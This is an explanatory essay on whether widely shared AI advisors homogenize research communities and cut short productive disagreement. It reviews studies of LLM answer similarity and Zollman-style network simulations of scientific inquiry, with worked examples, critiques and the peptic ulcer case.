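# Shared AI Advisors and Productive Disagreement in Inquiry

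## The worry and the kinds of diversity it concerns

A shared AI advisor is an AI model, or a small number of very similar ones, that many people consult on the same questions. Researchers in philosophy, psychology and computer science have begun to ask how such an advisor affects an epistemic community, a group of people who work on the same question and learn from one another's results. They worry mainly that the advisor may remove disagreements that would have helped the group find the truth.

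Suppose a hundred laboratories study the same disease, there are two hypotheses about its cause, A and B, and no laboratory has the resources to pursue both. Left to decide for themselves, the laboratories would probably split, because some group leaders trained with people who favour B, some own equipment that suits A, and some read the early results differently. Suppose instead that all hundred ask the same AI model, which recommends A every time, with good reasons, and ninety-five take the advice. The field has saved years if A is correct, but if B is correct, only five laboratories are in a position to discover it, while the other ninety-five publish work on A.

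Each laboratory in this story behaves sensibly, but what is sensible for one researcher can still be bad for the field. Philosophers of science noticed this long before AI. *The value of epistemic disagreement in scientific practice* (De Cruz and De Smedt, 2013) discusses Joseph Priestley, who may have been unreasonable to defend the phlogiston theory of combustion for as long as he did, though his work turned out to be valuable for chemistry. The harm in the laboratories' case is premature convergence, which is agreement on an inferior option before anyone has tested the better one enough.

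### Why one model gives many people similar answers

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program whose core task is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*). Developers train it to do this on enormous collections of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Prediction of this kind favours common continuations over rare ones. The program usually picks each token partly by chance, so two people who ask the same question seldom get the same sentences, but the substance often matches because both answers are drawn from the same probabilities.

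Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions from several openly available models and found that a model's answers to the same question read as paraphrases of one another. They also tried to change a model's habits by adding a metaphor that likened time to a sandwich to the examples for its further training. When they then asked a hundred times for a metaphor about time, the most common answer, at 48%, was still that time is a river. The model picked up the sandwich metaphor only when they repeated it five to seven times. They conclude that the sameness probably arises in the first, general stage of training and that later stages amplify it.

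AI models can give similar answers that are all correct. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked leading models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Every answer was Euclid's classical proof, although mathematicians know at least 200 proofs. This doesn't matter to a student who needs only one, but it would matter to a hundred mathematicians looking for a technique that might carry over to a new problem.

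How much this matters depends on how many people consult such models, and for what. The publisher Springer Nature surveyed 10,480 researchers in 117 countries or economies in March 2026. According to its press release, *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026), nearly half often use AI to gather information and edit. The share was around 48% among researchers with less than three years' experience and around 34% among those with twenty years or more. General-purpose models made up 75.9% of the tools respondents mentioned, which suggests most people rely on the same type of product, though not necessarily the same model.

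Smaller surveys from 2026 had similar results. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed about 600 scientists for Google and found that nearly half use some form of AI every day (*AI in Science*, 2026). Российская газета's *Около 85% ученых применяют искусственный интеллект в своей работе* (2026) describes a Russian survey of about 1,200 scientists, in which 85% used AI and 68% used generative services at least once a week. PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found that more than 80% of 1,260 social scientists had tried chatbots in their research but only 20% had adopted coding agents. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because Google and Anthropic sell these products and people who like AI may be more willing to answer questions about it, but it seems safe to conclude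 that regular use is now common.

Most of this use is unlike what the hundred laboratories did. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists enrolled in an OpenAI plan for academic researchers. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages, but 68% of the scientists had also used the tools to explore or refine research ideas, according to an account by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026). Scientists asked the model to improve an idea they already had in about 36% of the messages about ideas, brought a specific question in about 35%, and asked the model to propose the research question in about 23%. These scientists had signed up for an AI plan and are probably keener on AI than most, but it is not rare for researchers to ask models what to investigate.

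### Five things that can become more alike

Homogenization is a fall in the differences between people or between the things they produce. The word is of little use until one says which differences. At least five matter here:

- Wording: the phrases in which people express their work or, in computer code, the names and layout they choose.
- Ideas: the hypotheses, explanations and solutions that people come up with.
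- Methods: the experiments, data and techniques with which they investigate.
- Topics: the questions they work on at all.
- Beliefs: what they take to be true, and how confident they are of it.

A study of programmers shows how much these kinds of diversity can diverge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examined 61,565 public entries to 285 contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive program for a given task. The entries date from 2019 to mid-2026, a period that includes the arrival of AI coding assistants. Burtch measured similarity both by comparing the literal text of the code and by using a neural network that represents what the code is meant to do. In Burtch's tests on artificial examples, the network placed programs with the same approach close together even when their variable names differed.

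Burtch found that entries to a contest grew steadily more alike in their text after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but found no significant change in how similar their approaches were. The same held for contestants who had competed before the release, so an influx of beginners does not explain the convergence. It was strongest in routine matters such as variable names and data loading, and absent from the choice of machine-learning algorithm. Programmers often fix a "random seed", an arbitrary number that lets others reproduce a result, and many have long chosen 42 as a nod to a Douglas Adams novel. Burtch estimates that about 42% of the entries that set a seed used that number when ChatGPT came out. By May 2026 the figure was 91.9%.

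Wording on Kaggle became less varied, but Burtch detected no similar change in methods. However, in contests with more signs of AI use, approaches were also somewhat more alike, with an effect about half as large as the one for text. Kaggle also rewards people who find something their rivals have missed, which a less competitive setting may not do.

Burtch's explanation is that contestants tell the assistant which algorithm they want but leave the seed to it, so their choices stay varied except where they delegate them. If that is right, the Kaggle result offers limited reassurance about the hundred laboratories, because a laboratory that asks a model which hypothesis to pursue has delegated the choice where variety matters.

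A hundred group leaders could also write a hundred quite different grant applications, all for hypothesis A. Or all of them could believe A is more likely while forty work on B because that field is less crowded. Physics World reported on a study in which papers that used AI covered a range of subjects almost 5% narrower, but a study of topics does not measure what researchers believe. The worry about premature convergence concerns the option each laboratory pursues, which is a matter of ideas, methods and topics. Beliefs matter insofar as people act on them, and uniform wording alone does very little harm to the search for the disease's cause.

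### Which disagreements are worth keeping

Productive disagreement is disagreement that leads people to gather different evidence or find errors. De Cruz and De Smedt trace an example in detail. In 2003 excavators on the Indonesian island of Flores found the bones of a hominin about a metre tall, with a brain only slightly larger than a chimpanzee's. The discoverers declared a new species, *Homo floresiensis*. Other specialists held that the bones came from modern humans with a growth disorder.

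Supporters of the new species pointed to the wrist bones, which look primitive. Their opponents replied that certain growth disorders, including a form of cretinism, can produce such a wrist. The supporters then compared the skeletons with people who had this form of cretinism, and argued that the Flores brain was too small and the feet too long to fit the diagnosis. It seems unlikely that anyone would have made that comparison without an opponent to persuade. De Cruz and De Smedt say the dispute produced new evidence, prompted a second look at old evidence and helped check confirmation bias (the habit of noticing whatever supports one's own view). The question was still open when they wrote, ten years after the find.

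*The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) brings together research on why this happens. Someone who denies a claim is expected to give reasons, so more evidence reaches the group. Each side also searches hardest for support for its own view and for faults in the other's, so a bias that is a flaw in one person becomes useful in a group. According to the same work, only relevant disagreement helps.

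No evidence will move some other disagreements. This seems to happen when people discount what the other side finds. *Scientific Polarization* (2017) presents a mathematical model of scientists who treat evidence as less certain when it comes from someone they disagree with. The habit is defensible, since scientists have to judge how reliable their colleagues are, but in the model it can split the community into lasting camps and make it worse at reaching true beliefs. The paper's real-world example is the long conflict over Lyme disease. A dispute can still produce evidence when it is what philosophers call deep, meaning that the parties share a goal but differ over which ways of forming beliefs are reliable, and have no agreed evidence that could settle the matter. De Cruz and De Smedt class the Flores dispute as deep, and it produced a good deal of evidence.

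These conditions could look the same in an opinion poll. A field split evenly between A and B might be testing both hypotheses rigorously, or it might consist of two camps that no longer read each other's papers. An advisor that brought the two camps to agreement might help the field. Evidence that AI makes people's opinions more alike therefore doesn't by itself show harm.

### The argument in four premises

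The worry can now take the form of an explicit argument.

Premise 1: On some problems, a community does better if its members pursue different options for a time.

Premise 2: A shared advisor gives different people similar answers.

Premise 3: People who receive similar answers come to hold more similar ideas, beliefs or projects.

Premise 4: The advisor's accuracy does not make up for the loss.

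Conclusion: On those problems, a community that relies on a shared advisor inquires less well than it would without one.

The argument works only if the differences that disappear under premise 3 are the same ones that are valuable under premise 1. Someone who supports premise 3 with a study of prose style and premise 1 with a model of scientists choosing between treatments has not shown that they are the same.

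Support for premise 1 comes mostly from mathematical models and computer simulations, and partly from group experiments and historical cases, such as the years when most doctors dismissed a bacterial cause of stomach ulcers. In these models, groups benefit from transient diversity, meaning differences in what people pursue that last long enough to test the options and then give way to agreement. A simulation can show that this benefit follows from certain assumptions, but determining whether cancer research or macroeconomics meets those assumptions is a separate and harder task.

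Premise 2 is the easiest to test, since anyone can ask a model the same question many times and count the distinct answers. But real users phrase their questions differently and supply their own data and half-formed views. Kirsten and colleagues therefore distinguish the variety that appears in ordinary use from the variety a user can get by asking for alternatives. Tests that use real people's varied questions bear on the premise more directly than a thousand repetitions of one prompt.

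Premise 3 describes the step from an AI's answer to a change in someone's research. People ignore advice, edit it and combine it with what they know. The best evidence on this step comes from experiments that give some people an AI model and others none, and from records of finished work such as the Kaggle entries or published papers. Opinion is much easier to find. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports that Elisabeth Bik, a consultant on research integrity, fears that scientists who get their ideas from AI will crowd into the same fashionable topics. In the same article, Chris Liao, a co-author of the OpenAI study, says it is an open question how many AI-generated ideas end up in papers. The scientists in the Google survey reported a tilt toward safer questions but also more insights from across fields, so even the self-reports are mixed.

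Premise 4 requires a comparison, and a numerical example shows why the premise is not obvious. Suppose the model picks the correct hypothesis nine times in ten, and a laboratory that decides alone picks it six times in ten. If all hundred laboratories follow the model, nobody works on the correct hypothesis for one question in ten. If they decide independently, about forty laboratories back a wrong hypothesis on each question, but at least one almost always works on the correct one. Which community learns more depends on how quickly laboratories working on a wrong hypothesis discover the mistake. It also depends on whether the laboratories would have decided independently, since people with the same training and textbooks make many of the same mistakes even without AI. Relevant evidence includes simulations that vary the advisor's accuracy and measurements of how often models and human experts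 go wrong on the same cases.

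## Why slower communication can help a community find the truth

Premise 1 is the claim that temporary differences in what people pursue can help a community. Its best-known support is a computer model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, in which scientists more often settle on the better of two methods when they see fewer of their colleagues' results. Zollman introduced the model in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) and published a more general version in the journal *Erkenntnis* in 2010. In the model, scientists' beliefs affect which evidence they collect next, so a group that agrees too early may stop collecting the evidence that would have corrected it. Sharing more results can therefore hurt the group, even though extra evidence usually makes a person's beliefs more accurate.

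### The bandit problem

A gambler must choose between two slot machines that pay out at different rates. The gambler doesn't know the rates and can learn about a machine only by playing it, but every play on the worse machine costs money. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", and became interested in it in the 1950s as a way to think about medical trials. A doctor running a trial wants to find out which treatment works, but also wants to give each patient the one that currently looks better.

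Zollman argues that scientists choosing a line of research are in much the same position. A researcher studying stomach ulcers in the 1950s could look for a bacterium or for better ways to reduce stomach acid, and would learn little about the option they didn't choose.

Even a single gambler can settle permanently on the worse machine. In an example of Zollman's, someone expects the first machine to pay 25% of the time and the second 75%. They are right about the second machine, but the first pays 80% of the time. They play the second machine and win about as often as they expected, so nothing prompts them to try the first, and they never learn that it is better. This is lock-in, a state in which a person or community keeps a belief because their own activity no longer produces evidence against it.

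Other gamblers can help, since one of them may try the neglected machine and report back, but they can also make things worse. In *Learning from Neighbours*, the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal (1998) built the model that Zollman adapted, in which many people face the same choice and each sees the results of certain others. They proved that if information can travel between any two people, directly or through others, everyone gets the same payoff in the long run. If one option is better than the other, everyone therefore ends up with the same option, but it may be the worse one.

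An earlier version of the paper, *Learning from Neighbors* (1996), gives an example of how that can happen. An endless line of people choose between an old technique that works half the time and a new one that is better. Each person sees their own results, those of the neighbour on either side, and those of five people whom everyone watches. Bala and Goyal call these five the Royal Family. Everyone starts out mildly optimistic about the new technique and tries it in the first round, so together they produce an infinite amount of evidence in its favour.

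Now suppose that the new technique works 60% of the time, but all five members of the Royal Family fail with it. The chance of this is 0.4 to the fifth power, or about 1%. Each person sees those five failures, against at most three successes from themselves and their neighbours. If everyone was only mildly optimistic to begin with, between 50% and 69% sure that the new technique was better, a balance of two failures is enough to send them all back to the old one. They then learn nothing more about the new technique, so they never try it again.

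Bala and Goyal prove that without the Royal Family, the same society settles on the better technique with probability 1. In an endless line of people, some will have local results that never turn bad enough to discourage them, and the others eventually learn from those people. The proof relies on groups of people who draw on entirely separate sources, so that one run of bad luck can't affect them all. A real society is finite and could be unlucky everywhere at once, but in simulations of people in a circle with no Royal Family, the chance of failure fell quickly as the circle grew.

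Some evidence suggests that people behave similarly. In an experiment reported in *Learning in Networks*, Choi, Goyal and colleagues gave each participant a private clue, asked for a guess, and then let participants repeatedly revise their guesses after seeing their neighbours' guesses. The network with a Royal Family was the most likely of the three kinds of large network to sustain a wrong consensus. This supports the idea that a few widely watched people can mislead a crowd. But participants could not run new trials, so the experiment doesn't test whether a misled crowd would stop gathering the evidence it needs.

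### How Zollman's model works

In the 2010 version, a small group of scientists repeatedly choose between two methods whose success rates nobody knows. Each scientist's belief about a method is a beta distribution, a curve over possible success rates from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, a and b. The curve's height at a rate u is proportional to u^(a−1) × (1−u)^(b−1). Its mean, a/(a+b), is the scientist's estimate of the method's success rate.

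The values a and b work roughly like counts of successes and failures that the scientist has already seen. If the scientist then observes s successes in n trials of the method, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence) changes (a, b) to (a+s, b+n−s). The new estimate is (a+s)/(a+b+n), so the starting belief counts for less as the number of trials grows.

Every round, each scientist runs a batch of trials using the method with the higher estimate and shares the results with the colleagues they are linked to. All the scientists then update on their own results and their linked colleagues' results, trusting both equally. The network of links stays the same throughout.

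Scientists in the model never try the method that looks worse just to learn about it. Zollman gives several reasons for this assumption. Tenure, prizes and grants reward short-term success, which discourages scientists from investing years in something that looks inferior. Also, a scientist who can read a colleague's results learns as much from the colleague's experiment as from their own, so each has a reason to leave the exploring to someone else, and possibly nobody explores.

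### Three scientists and two methods

A small example shows how the extra links cause harm. Suppose everyone knows that method A, an established treatment, works half the time. Zollman's 2007 version also gave one method a known success rate. Method B is new, and nobody knows that its true success rate is 0.6. Three scientists hold slightly different but favourable beliefs about B, so each tries it on ten patients in the first round. They get 3, 4 and 7 successes, which is disappointing overall.

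The table gives each scientist's estimate of B's success rate before and after the first round. In the last column, the scientists are connected in a line, 1–2–3, so scientists 1 and 3 see scientist 2's results but not each other's.

| Scientist | Starting belief | Estimate before | Own successes in 10 | Estimate if all share | Estimate on the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(3,2) | 0.60 | 3 | 17/35 = 0.486 | 10/25 = 0.400 |
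| 2 | Beta(4,3) | 0.57 | 4 | 18/37 = 0.486 | 18/37 = 0.486 |
| 3 | Beta(2,1) | 0.67 | 7 | 16/33 = 0.485 | 13/23 = 0.565 |

If all three share their results, each sees 14 successes in 30 trials. Every estimate falls to about 0.49, just below the 0.5 that method A offers, so all three switch to A in the second round. Since A's success rate is already known, later results can't change their minds, and they have dropped the better treatment for good. This takes only moderate bad luck, since a treatment with a true rate of 0.6 produces 14 or fewer successes in 30 trials about one time in ten.

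On the line, the first two scientists also give up on B. The third doesn't know about the first's three successes in ten, so their estimate is 13/23 and they keep using B. If B now performs at its true average, the third scientist gets 6 successes in 10. The second scientist sees this, raises their estimate to 24/47, or 0.51, and returns to B. If results stay average, the first scientist returns after three more rounds. Testing of B would have ended on the line too if the third scientist had got three successes or fewer in that batch, but the chance of that is only about 5%.

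The third scientist's belief on the line is no better founded than the others'. Someone who wanted the most accurate estimate of B after one round should use all 30 trials and would reasonably conclude that B is probably a little worse than A. The group benefits because one member has incomplete evidence, which happens to keep B in use.

### What the simulations found

Zollman's own settings make the choice much harder. The two methods succeed with probabilities 0.5 and 0.499. Each scientist runs 1,000 trials per round, so the better method produces on average one more success than the worse, while chance typically moves the count by about 16 in either direction. Zollman drew each scientist's starting values of a and b at random from between 0 and 4, so a single batch of results outweighs the initial beliefs. A simulation counted as a success only if every scientist had settled on the better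 method after 10,000 rounds.

Zollman compared three networks of scientists. In the cycle, the scientists form a ring and each sees the results of two neighbours. The wheel adds a person in the middle who exchanges results with everyone. In the complete network, every scientist sees every result, as they might if they all consulted an AI model that relayed them. Scientists in the cycle found the better method most often, followed by those in the wheel and then those in the complete network.

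Zollman also tested every possible network of up to six people, in case the ranking came from some peculiarity of these three shapes. On average, networks with a larger share of the possible links did worse. The order of the three networks stayed the same when the difference between the two success rates changed, but Zollman cautions that the size of the advantage depends on that difference. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) disputes how far the result extends beyond settings like these.

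The complete network fails because the scientists correct overestimates but not underestimates. Suppose that the early batches make the worse method look slightly too good, at 0.505, and the better one slightly too bad, at 0.490. Everyone adopts the worse method. As they use it, its estimate drifts down toward its true value of 0.499, but nobody is using the better method any more, so its estimate stays at 0.490 and the group stays with the worse method. On a cycle, different people see different early batches, so it is more likely that someone will see good enough results from the better method to keep using it.

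Sharing everything does harm in the bandit problem because scientists get evidence only about the method they use, which isn't true of many scientific questions. If they got evidence about both methods whichever one they used, the 0.490 estimate would also drift toward its true value, and sharing everything would do no harm. Astronomers who share one survey of the sky may all prefer the same theory and still collect data that bear on its rivals. The hundred laboratories with two hypotheses about a disease are closer to the bandit problem if work on hypothesis A provides little evidence about B, and further from it if a failed experiment on A counts as evidence for B.

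A sparse network can also slow a community down, because it protects weak ideas as well as good ones when nobody can yet tell them apart. Zollman's 2007 abstract reports a robust trade-off between how reliably a community reaches the correct conclusion and how fast it gets there. If B's true rate had been 0.4, the three scientists would have been right to drop it after the first round, and with full sharing they would have done so. On the line, the third scientist would have kept using B and, with average results, would have needed two more rounds to give it up, putting twenty patients on the inferior treatment.

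### Stubborn scientists

Scientists who are slow to change their minds can have the same effect as scientists who hear less. In the model, larger values of a and b make a scientist more stubborn. Two scientists who start with Beta(4,4) and Beta(50,50) both estimate 0.5, but after seeing 8 successes in 12 trials, the first moves to 0.60 and the second only to 0.52.

Suppose the three scientists had held the same opinions about B twenty times as firmly, starting from Beta(60,40), Beta(80,60) and Beta(40,20). After sharing all 30 disappointing results, they would have had estimates of 0.57, 0.55 and 0.60. All three would have kept testing B, and no one would have needed to withhold results. Karl Popper suggested something like this informally, arguing that science needs a limited amount of dogmatism because nobody can find out what a theory is worth unless somebody defends it.

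Zollman tested the idea on networks of seven people by raising the upper limit for the starting values of a and b. With a limit of 1,000, the results were much the same as before. At around 3,000, the cycle, the wheel and the complete network performed about equally well, and all did slightly worse than the best network at either extreme. At higher limits the order reversed, and with very extreme beliefs the complete network was by far the best of the three. The complete network improved as its members became more stubborn, while the sparser networks got worse.

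The sparse networks got worse because scientists who firmly favoured the worse method saw too little evidence to change their minds. A scientist who begins with Beta(2800, 4200) on the better method is firmly convinced that it works 40% of the time, when it really works 50% of the time. If this scientist correctly puts the worse method at 0.499, they need to see about 693,000 trials of the better one before they switch to it. One colleague using the better method would take 693 rounds to produce that many, while six colleagues who all use it and share everything would need about 116. On a cycle the scientist has only two neighbours, and if both are just as firmly attached to the worse method, the scientist sees no trials of the better one.

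In Zollman's simulations, many of the sparsely connected groups with extreme beliefs had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds, which he counts as failure. Stubbornness and poor communication together are therefore worse than either alone. Stubbornness keeps a group testing both options, but when communication is poor, members don't see the evidence that would eventually have persuaded them to give one up.

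Zollman concludes that communities in these models benefit from transient diversity, which must last for a while and then end. Limited communication and stubbornness are two ways to produce it. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* extends the idea to a wider class of problems and argues that many known ways to improve a group's solutions work because they preserve differences for a while. Its examples include people's tendency to stick with what they were already doing and errors in passing on ideas. On this view, a shared advisor would do harm only to the extent that it shortened the period of diversity, and a community that was already too stubborn might be better off with one.

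Zollman also takes the model to show that what is rational for a scientist can differ from what is good for science, since a community may do better when its members ignore available data or cling to their first opinions. *Communication and Diversity* (2014), a set of lecture slides on the model, raises a doubt about this. Zollman judges each scientist by whether they respond correctly to their evidence, but judges the group by whether it reliably ends up with the best method, so the conflict may come partly from using two standards. The same slides cite later work by Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks, who judged individuals and groups by roughly the same standard of reliability and found that individual and group rationality can still differ, at least on some precise versions of the question.

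### The ulcer case

Zollman's historical example is research on peptic ulcers, sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. In the late nineteenth century, some researchers blamed bacteria and others excess acid. In Zollman's account, both ideas had followers until the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer published *Investigation of the Gastric Mucosa Spirochetes of the Human* in 1954. Palmer had examined tissue from more than a thousand people and found no bacteria living in the stomach, and he attributed earlier sightings to contamination. Persuaded by the study, researchers dropped the bacterial hypothesis and worked on acid for about thirty years. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, treated ulcers with antibiotics from 1958 and reported good results, but he could not get them published, and the authorities eventually fined him.

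Palmer was wrong. In 1979 the Australian pathologist Robin Warren saw bacteria in a stomach sample treated with a silver stain, which makes these bacteria easier to see. Warren and his colleague Barry Marshall then examined 100 consecutive patients, and reported in *Unidentified curved bacilli in the stomach* (1984) finding spiral or curved bacteria in 58 of them, including almost all of those with ulcers. Many doctors remained doubtful, and Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, and fell ill. According to *Quantifying Evidence for Competing Biomedical Hypotheses using Large Language Models*, general acceptance came only in 1994, when the US National Institutes of Health reached a consensus. Warren and Marshall won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

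In the model's terms, research on acid and research on bacteria are the two slot machines, and Palmer's study is an unlucky batch of results that everyone saw. Zollman suggests that researchers might have found the cause sooner if fewer people had read Palmer, or if more of them had been too committed to the bacterial theory to believe him. If both had been true, he adds, the dispute might still be going on.

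Historians and philosophers of science have challenged most of the links in this story. Šešelja and Straßer, in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, argue that Palmer's study was weaker than its reputation suggests, because he used a common tissue stain that shows these bacteria poorly. Palmer cited a small 1940 study that had found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients and included a warning about this problem. Contrary to Zollman, Šešelja and Straßer think information probably flowed too slowly between ulcer researchers, since wider knowledge of the earlier warning would have given people a reason to doubt Palmer. They add that this needs more research into the sociology of the field.

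A more damaging objection is that it seems Palmer's study could not have driven researchers away from the bacterial hypothesis, because hardly any were working on it at the time. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the English-language medical literature for papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the decade before Palmer's study. Of the 162 papers they analysed, 145 mentioned acid. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those just listed them among many candidates. The search excluded papers in other languages and from before 1943, so there may have been a turning point earlier than Palmer's study.

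Radomski and colleagues propose other reasons for the decline. Earlier researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria for ulcers, and others could not reproduce their findings. Surgeons had found that cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion relieved ulcers, which made acid seem more useful to study. Many doctors attributed ulcers to stress, especially after they became common among soldiers in the Second World War. By the 1940s researchers were considering many causes that might act together, and few were simply choosing between acid and bacteria.

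Even on Zollman's version of events, the case fits the model only loosely. Bad results in the model come from chance, so enough further trials will correct them, but Palmer's came from an unsuitable stain. A hundred more teams using the same stain would probably have found no bacteria either, even if they had read few of one another's papers. The field lacked someone who looked in a different way, and the model has no room for that because its scientists can only choose between two methods. A related problem, raised in the slides on Zollman's model, is that its success rates are fixed, while real methods often improve as people learn to use them and later yield less once the easy applications are gone. The prospects of a search for stomach bacteria, for example, depended heavily on whether it used a silver stain.

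The ulcer case still shows lock-in much like the model's. For decades few people looked for bacteria in ulcer patients, so few produced evidence that bacteria mattered, and treatments aimed at acid worked well enough to seem worth improving. Patients suffered as a result. The case is fair evidence that a field can lose something by abandoning a hypothesis too soon, but poor evidence that good communication led this field to abandon it.

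A replacement example may be hard to find. Radomski and colleagues point out that it would need a community that abandoned the better hypothesis, mainly because misleading results had spread widely. They know of few cases in which a community abandoned the better hypothesis at all. The famous ones are geologists' rejection of continental drift and the long neglect of Mendel's genetics, and neither seems to have happened mainly because misleading results spread. When a misleading result appears, a field more often splits into camps, and wide circulation gives more people a chance to find the mistake. In Zollman's model, wide circulation can't expose errors, only spread them, because the scientists take every reported result at face value.

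## When limited communication helps and when it does not

Zollman gave the scientists in his model a very hard problem, a choice between two almost equally good methods. The philosophers Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reran his simulations with easier problems and larger communities. Their paper, *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that sparse networks helped only in a small range of cases.

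### Easier problems

Rosenstock and colleagues mainly used the 2007 version of the model, in which an established method works half the time and a new one is slightly better. They varied the new method's success rate from 0.501 to 0.7, the number of trials each scientist ran per round from 1 to 6,000, and the number of scientists from 4 to 100. For each setting, they ran at least 10,000 simulations and compared the cycle with the complete network.

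With ten scientists running 1,000 trials a round, the cycle's advantage was under two percentage points when the new method's success rate was 0.51, and it disappeared at 0.525. The advantage also shrank with more trials per round or more scientists. In all these cases, the community has enough data that bad luck is unlikely to mislead everyone at once. The order of the networks never reversed, which fits Zollman's report, but Rosenstock and colleagues found no measurable difference across most of the range.

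The sparse network was still slower. With 100 scientists and a success rate of 0.501, the complete network settled on the better method in 99.12% of simulations and the cycle in 100%. The complete network took 20 rounds on average, and the cycle took 1,977.

Limited communication therefore helps only when good evidence is scarce, which is when ignoring a colleague's data seems strangest. Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies. Scientists could keep investigating a theory that looks less promising, or a field could demand more data before it accepts or rejects one. Either way, everyone could still use all the evidence. Kummerfeld and Zollman had already built a model in which scientists sometimes try the option that looks worse. When they do this often enough, complete networks outperform cycles. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling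 in the Philosophy of Science* (2023), scientists in that model who act in their own interest leave too much of the exploring to others.

Rosenstock and colleagues still call the need for transient diversity a robust finding, because it held in all the models they discussed, whether diversity came from sparse networks, stubbornness or exploration. Premise 1 depends only on this weaker claim. It requires that something keep scientists from all dropping an option too early, but not that they communicate less. Zollman now limits the claim to difficult problems. In *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), a survey of the field, he writes that diversity has little value on easy problems because people are likely to solve those on their own.

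### Criticism and caution

The scientists in Zollman's model switch methods as soon as the other one looks even slightly better, and never criticise one another. Frey and Šešelja (2018), in *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, changed these assumptions and found that the effect of connectedness depends heavily on context.

Frey and Šešelja describe the model in a companion paper, *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*. Two theories start with almost equal probabilities of yielding supporting evidence, 0.5 and 0.499. Every hundred rounds, the better theory's probability moves a thousandth of the remaining distance toward 1, and the worse theory's moves a thousandth of the remaining distance toward 0. Every community therefore finds the better theory eventually, so they measured how long groups of 4 to 11 scientists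 took to agree on it.

They then added criticism and two kinds of caution. Scientists receive criticism when they hear that the rival theory has done better than expected, and the success rate of their own theory then moves a further small step toward its true value, which is either 1 or 0. In some runs, scientists had inertia and switched theories only after the rival had looked better for ten rounds. In others, they treated the theories as equally good unless their estimates for the two differed by at least 0.1.

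The cycle beat the complete network only when scientists had neither form of caution. With either one, the complete network did as well or better. When scientists required a margin of 0.1, they were never all on the wrong theory at the same time.

Real scientists have a lot of inertia, since a laboratory that has bought equipment and trained students for one theory won't abandon that theory after a month of bad results. Sharing results is therefore less likely to do much harm in established fields. However, inertia only protects diversity that already exists. If an AI model had advised all hundred laboratories before they bought any equipment, inertia would keep them on whatever theory the model recommended.

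Frey and Šešelja also looked for runs that resembled the history of ulcer research, which they summarise as at least ninety years of work with about thirty years of agreement on acid. They selected the runs in which the wrong consensus took up less than a third of the time. About 7% of the cycle runs fitted this pattern, but only 0.6% of the complete-network runs did, because fully connected groups rarely pursued both theories for so long. They conclude that wide sharing probably didn't cause the neglect of bacteria. The comparison is rough, and it assumes that researchers pursued both theories until the 1950s, which Radomski and colleagues' survey of papers makes doubtful.

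A model with a different design casts some doubt on the benefit of transient diversity itself. In *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry*, Borg, Frey and colleagues (2019) simulated scientists who explore rival theories argument by argument and discover objections as they go. Diversity was associated with success only under specific conditions, and how the scientists evaluated theories also mattered. Rosenstock and colleagues' claim of robustness may therefore hold mainly for models closely related to Zollman's.

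None of these models is closely tied to data about real research. Šešelja (2022), in *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, argues that a highly idealised, unvalidated model shows only that an effect is possible, under conditions that remain unclear. That seems right for the bandit models, which give a good reason to look for premature convergence in real fields but can't show how common it is.

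### Search on rugged landscapes

Researchers often have far more than two options, and the difficulty is finding a good one. Biologists developed the NK landscape to study how genes work together, and others now use it to model this kind of search. In this model, a solution consists of N yes-or-no decisions. Each decision's contribution depends on its own setting and those of K other decisions, and the solution's score is the average of the N contributions.

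Suppose a laboratory must choose between old and new versions of its instrument, its way of preparing samples, and its form of analysis. N is then 3. Let K be 1, so that the instrument's contribution also depends on the preparation, the preparation's on the analysis, and the analysis's on the instrument. Modellers usually draw the contributions at random, but simple values are easier to follow. Say a choice contributes 0.6 if it and the choice it depends on are both old, 0.9 if both are new, 0.3 if only the choice itself is new, and 0.2 if only the other is new.

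| New choices | Contributions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 |
| One | 0.3, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.37 |
| Two | 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.47 |
| All three | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 |

A laboratory with only old choices can't improve by changing one choice at a time, since any single change lowers its score from 0.60 to 0.37. It is on a local peak, a solution better than all its neighbours but not the best overall. With K at 0 there would be just one peak, because a laboratory could improve each decision separately. As K rises, the landscape becomes more rugged, with more local peaks where a laboratory can get stuck.

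Suppose one laboratory has only old choices and another has two new ones. If the second sees the first's higher score and copies its choices, both stay at 0.60 permanently. If the second works alone for a while, changing one random choice per round and keeping only improvements, it has a one-in-three chance each round of reaching 0.90. The chance that it has done so after five rounds is about 87%, and the first laboratory can then copy its choices.

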